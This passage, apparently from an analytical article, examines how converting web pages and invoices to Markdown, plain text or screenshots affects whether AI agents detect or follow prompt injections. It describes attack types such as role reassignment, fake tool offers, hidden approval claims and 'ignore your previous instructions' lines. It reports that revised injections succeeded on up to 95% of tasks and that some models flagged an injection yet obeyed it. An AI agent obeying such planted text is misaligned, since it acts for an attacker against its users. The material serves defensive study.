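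The 3.9% figure from Khodayari and colleagues could also understate the risk from an attacker who can see a failure and try again, because they used injections exactly as they had found them. In tests that allowed revision, injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks before they were revised, depending on the agent, and on 31% to 95% afterwards.

### Tests on newer models

*BrowseSafe++* also avoids uncertainty about whether an injection survives conversion. It contains 38,675 pages with injections, most of them seen on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026, and a clean copy of each. Every page comes as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot, and Chen and colleagues used a model to verify that each injection appeared in all four formats.

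They then asked 16 models to detect the injections in the three text versions. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored almost the same on all three, with an F1 score of 0.916 on HTML and on the accessibility tree and 0.913 on Markdown. Format mattered more for some kinds of attack. In Markdown, the share detected fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for injections that assigned the model a new role, offered it a tool or overrode its preferences, but by only four points for those that openly told the model to ignore its previous instructions.

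The same model also caught different attacks in different versions. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model, detected 74% of attacks using its best single version and 88% when a flag on any of the three versions counted as a detection. This supports union scanning, although false alarms from the three versions would also add up.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, smaller models did worse on screenshots than on their best text versions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score fell from 0.832 to 0.787, and GPT-5.4 nano's fell from 0.784 to 0.375. The researchers didn't test the leading models on screenshots, so a company that plans to redraw its email as images would have to test the model it uses.

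About 86% of the injections in *BrowseSafe++* are in ordinary paragraphs, users' posts, shared documents or messages, where a visitor could normally see them. The drop in Markdown therefore suggests that markup helps with visible injections too, perhaps by showing that a passage is a comment rather than part of the article.

A model can detect an injection and still follow it. Chen and colleagues also ran 15 of the models as agents. In 74% of the cases where an agent followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page in the separate detection test. Khodayari and colleagues found six answers in which a model pointed out the injection and still obeyed it, in one case by switching to German.

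Chen and colleagues don't report how often the agents followed injections in each version of the page. Their results show that format affects detection in newer models, but not whether plain text still makes those models more likely to follow injections.

### Removing hidden text before conversion

Suppose the company's rewriter converts the fraudulent invoice to plain text before looking for hidden material. The conversion removes the styling that marked the approval claim as hidden. The plain-text result from Khodayari and colleagues applies here, because they removed the tags from their pages without first removing hidden text.

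If the rewriter removes hidden text while the styling is still available, the claim is gone before conversion, and the markup is no longer needed to detect it. The experiment didn't include this order, so it isn't evidence that plain text is dangerous after proper cleaning. Guo and Wei showed in their test that removing hidden elements helps, but they didn't compare cleaned HTML with cleaned plain text.

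*Agentic Compilation* (2026) describes a tool that cleans pages in the safer order. Before the model receives a page, the tool goes through its element tree once and deletes scripts and any elements hidden by either of two common style settings. It would miss white text on a white background. The cleaning also shortens the input by up to 85%, so a test of the whole tool couldn't separate any benefit of removing hidden text from any benefit of the shorter input.

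Some conversions probably remove injections by accident. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested AI services on a page with codes in its script blocks, including the kind that holds structured data for search engines. None of the services returned the codes. The paper infers that their software deletes the contents of script tags, which would also delete any injections that site owners put there. The study couldn't observe the conversion directly, and a company can't count on another service to delete script contents.

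Cleaning leaves visible instructions in place, and flattening the page may make them more effective, because plain text doesn't show where an article ends and a stranger's comment begins. Systems that mask or label untrusted content need the page's structure to find that boundary, so they also have to run before flattening.

### Tables, charts and short lines

Conversion can also damage a document that contains nothing deceptive. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) compares four converters on one 780-page document that included financial statements. One, cloudconvert, put up to 30 printed rows of a table into a single cell. Another, markitdown, separated the row labels from their figures, and no later program could reliably rejoin them. A third, docling, never finished. The researchers chose pymupdf4llm, which kept the columns aligned but garbled the table of contents.

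They don't present this as a general ranking of converters, which one document couldn't support. But the fault they found in markitdown would be serious in an invoice, and a filter that compared only the words would miss it because all the words are still there.

Columns cause similar trouble. Liu and Ming tested 16 PDF tools, and eight scrambled a two-column grid. Eight also failed on a three-column version. Tools can avoid this by working out the reading order from the positions of the words on the page.

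Developers discard some content on purpose to save tokens. The research agent's web reader in *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) removes footers, navigation bars, images and every link, then drops text fragments of fewer than ten words. This may suit long articles, but it could delete the line with the bank account number on an invoice, and it would delete the footer with the maximum safe pressure in Li's manual. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) converts web pages to Markdown and cuts them off at 50,000 characters, so a limit or exception near the end of a long page may never reach the model.

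Losing links and headings can also make filters less effective. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026) tests an agent that detects phishing sites on the same pages in HTML, Markdown and plain text. HTML and Markdown gave similar results, but plain text lowered the F1 score and recall by a few percentage points. The developers suggest that headings and links were useful clues.

Careful conversion can also make a document easier for a model to use. *CLEAR* (2026) tested models on questions about the figures in papers, giving each model either the original PDF or a Markdown version with written descriptions of the figures. Models did better with Markdown in four of six comparisons, and one open-weight model gained 12.3 percentage points. Only two questions failed with Markdown but not with the PDF. In both cases, the vision model that wrote the descriptions had given a wrong value for a chart with no printed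 labels.

In *CLEAR*, models that read Markdown could often open a figure's original image to check its description. With the same prompt, some setups never opened an image, while one did so for 58% of its answers. Keeping the original available therefore doesn't ensure that a model will open it.

An image of the page instead loses link addresses and alternative text, which is the accessibility objection to the second position. OCR can also misread what is there, as it did with very small print and non-English letters in *PhantomLint*'s three false alarms. These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often it does in a company's own mail. The company could find out by converting a few hundred of its past invoices and comparing the account numbers, amounts and dates with its records.

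### The price of redrawing

Liu and Ming's structural scan took under 0.3 seconds per paper, compared with over 20 seconds for drawing the pages and running OCR. The scan is faster partly because it only reports suspicious structures and doesn't recover the text that a person sees. A company that wants its assistant to work from the drawn page still has to draw and run OCR on every file, including those in which the scan finds nothing suspicious.

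Much of that computation goes into recovering the text. Chen and colleagues trained two small detectors that only decide whether a page contains an injection. The screenshot detector took 0.18 seconds per page, slightly less than the 0.21 seconds the text detector needed for HTML. Both ran on specialised processors, and the screenshot time doesn't include drawing the page, but the results suggest that a filter could check a drawn page quickly if it didn't have to recover the text.

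### Separating markup from length

An experiment could separate the two effects by adding a version that Khodayari and colleagues didn't use: plain text padded with harmless sentences until it is as long as the HTML. Let $P$ be the rate at which models follow injections in ordinary plain text, $P'$ the rate in padded plain text, and $H$ the rate in HTML. Then

$$P - H = (P - P') + (P' - H).$$

The left side is the 2.8-percentage-point gap that Khodayari and colleagues measured. On the right, $P - P'$ is the effect of length, and $P' - H$ is the effect of markup at equal length.

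The length comparison can follow *MINE* (2026), which expands each of 694 short test passages to about 4,000 words, so that every long passage has a short version to compare it with. A test of web pages should also keep the injection at the same relative position, confirm that it is present in every version, and use only pages that fit within every model's input limit.

Another HTML version could keep all the tags but replace the styles that hide the injection. If models followed the injection more often in that version, the hiding styles had probably helped them resist it. If the rate didn't change, the tags alone were probably enough to make the instruction look out of place.

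To test conversion after cleaning, the researchers would also need pages with visible injections. They would remove all hidden text from each page, then compare cleaned HTML with cleaned plain text of the same length. An agent with working tools should do the tasks, so that the results cover actions as well as answers.

The experiment would have to be large because current models rarely follow unrevised injections. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 independent runs per version. Khodayari and colleagues had 1,300 runs per version, which were not fully independent because they shared the same 100 injections.
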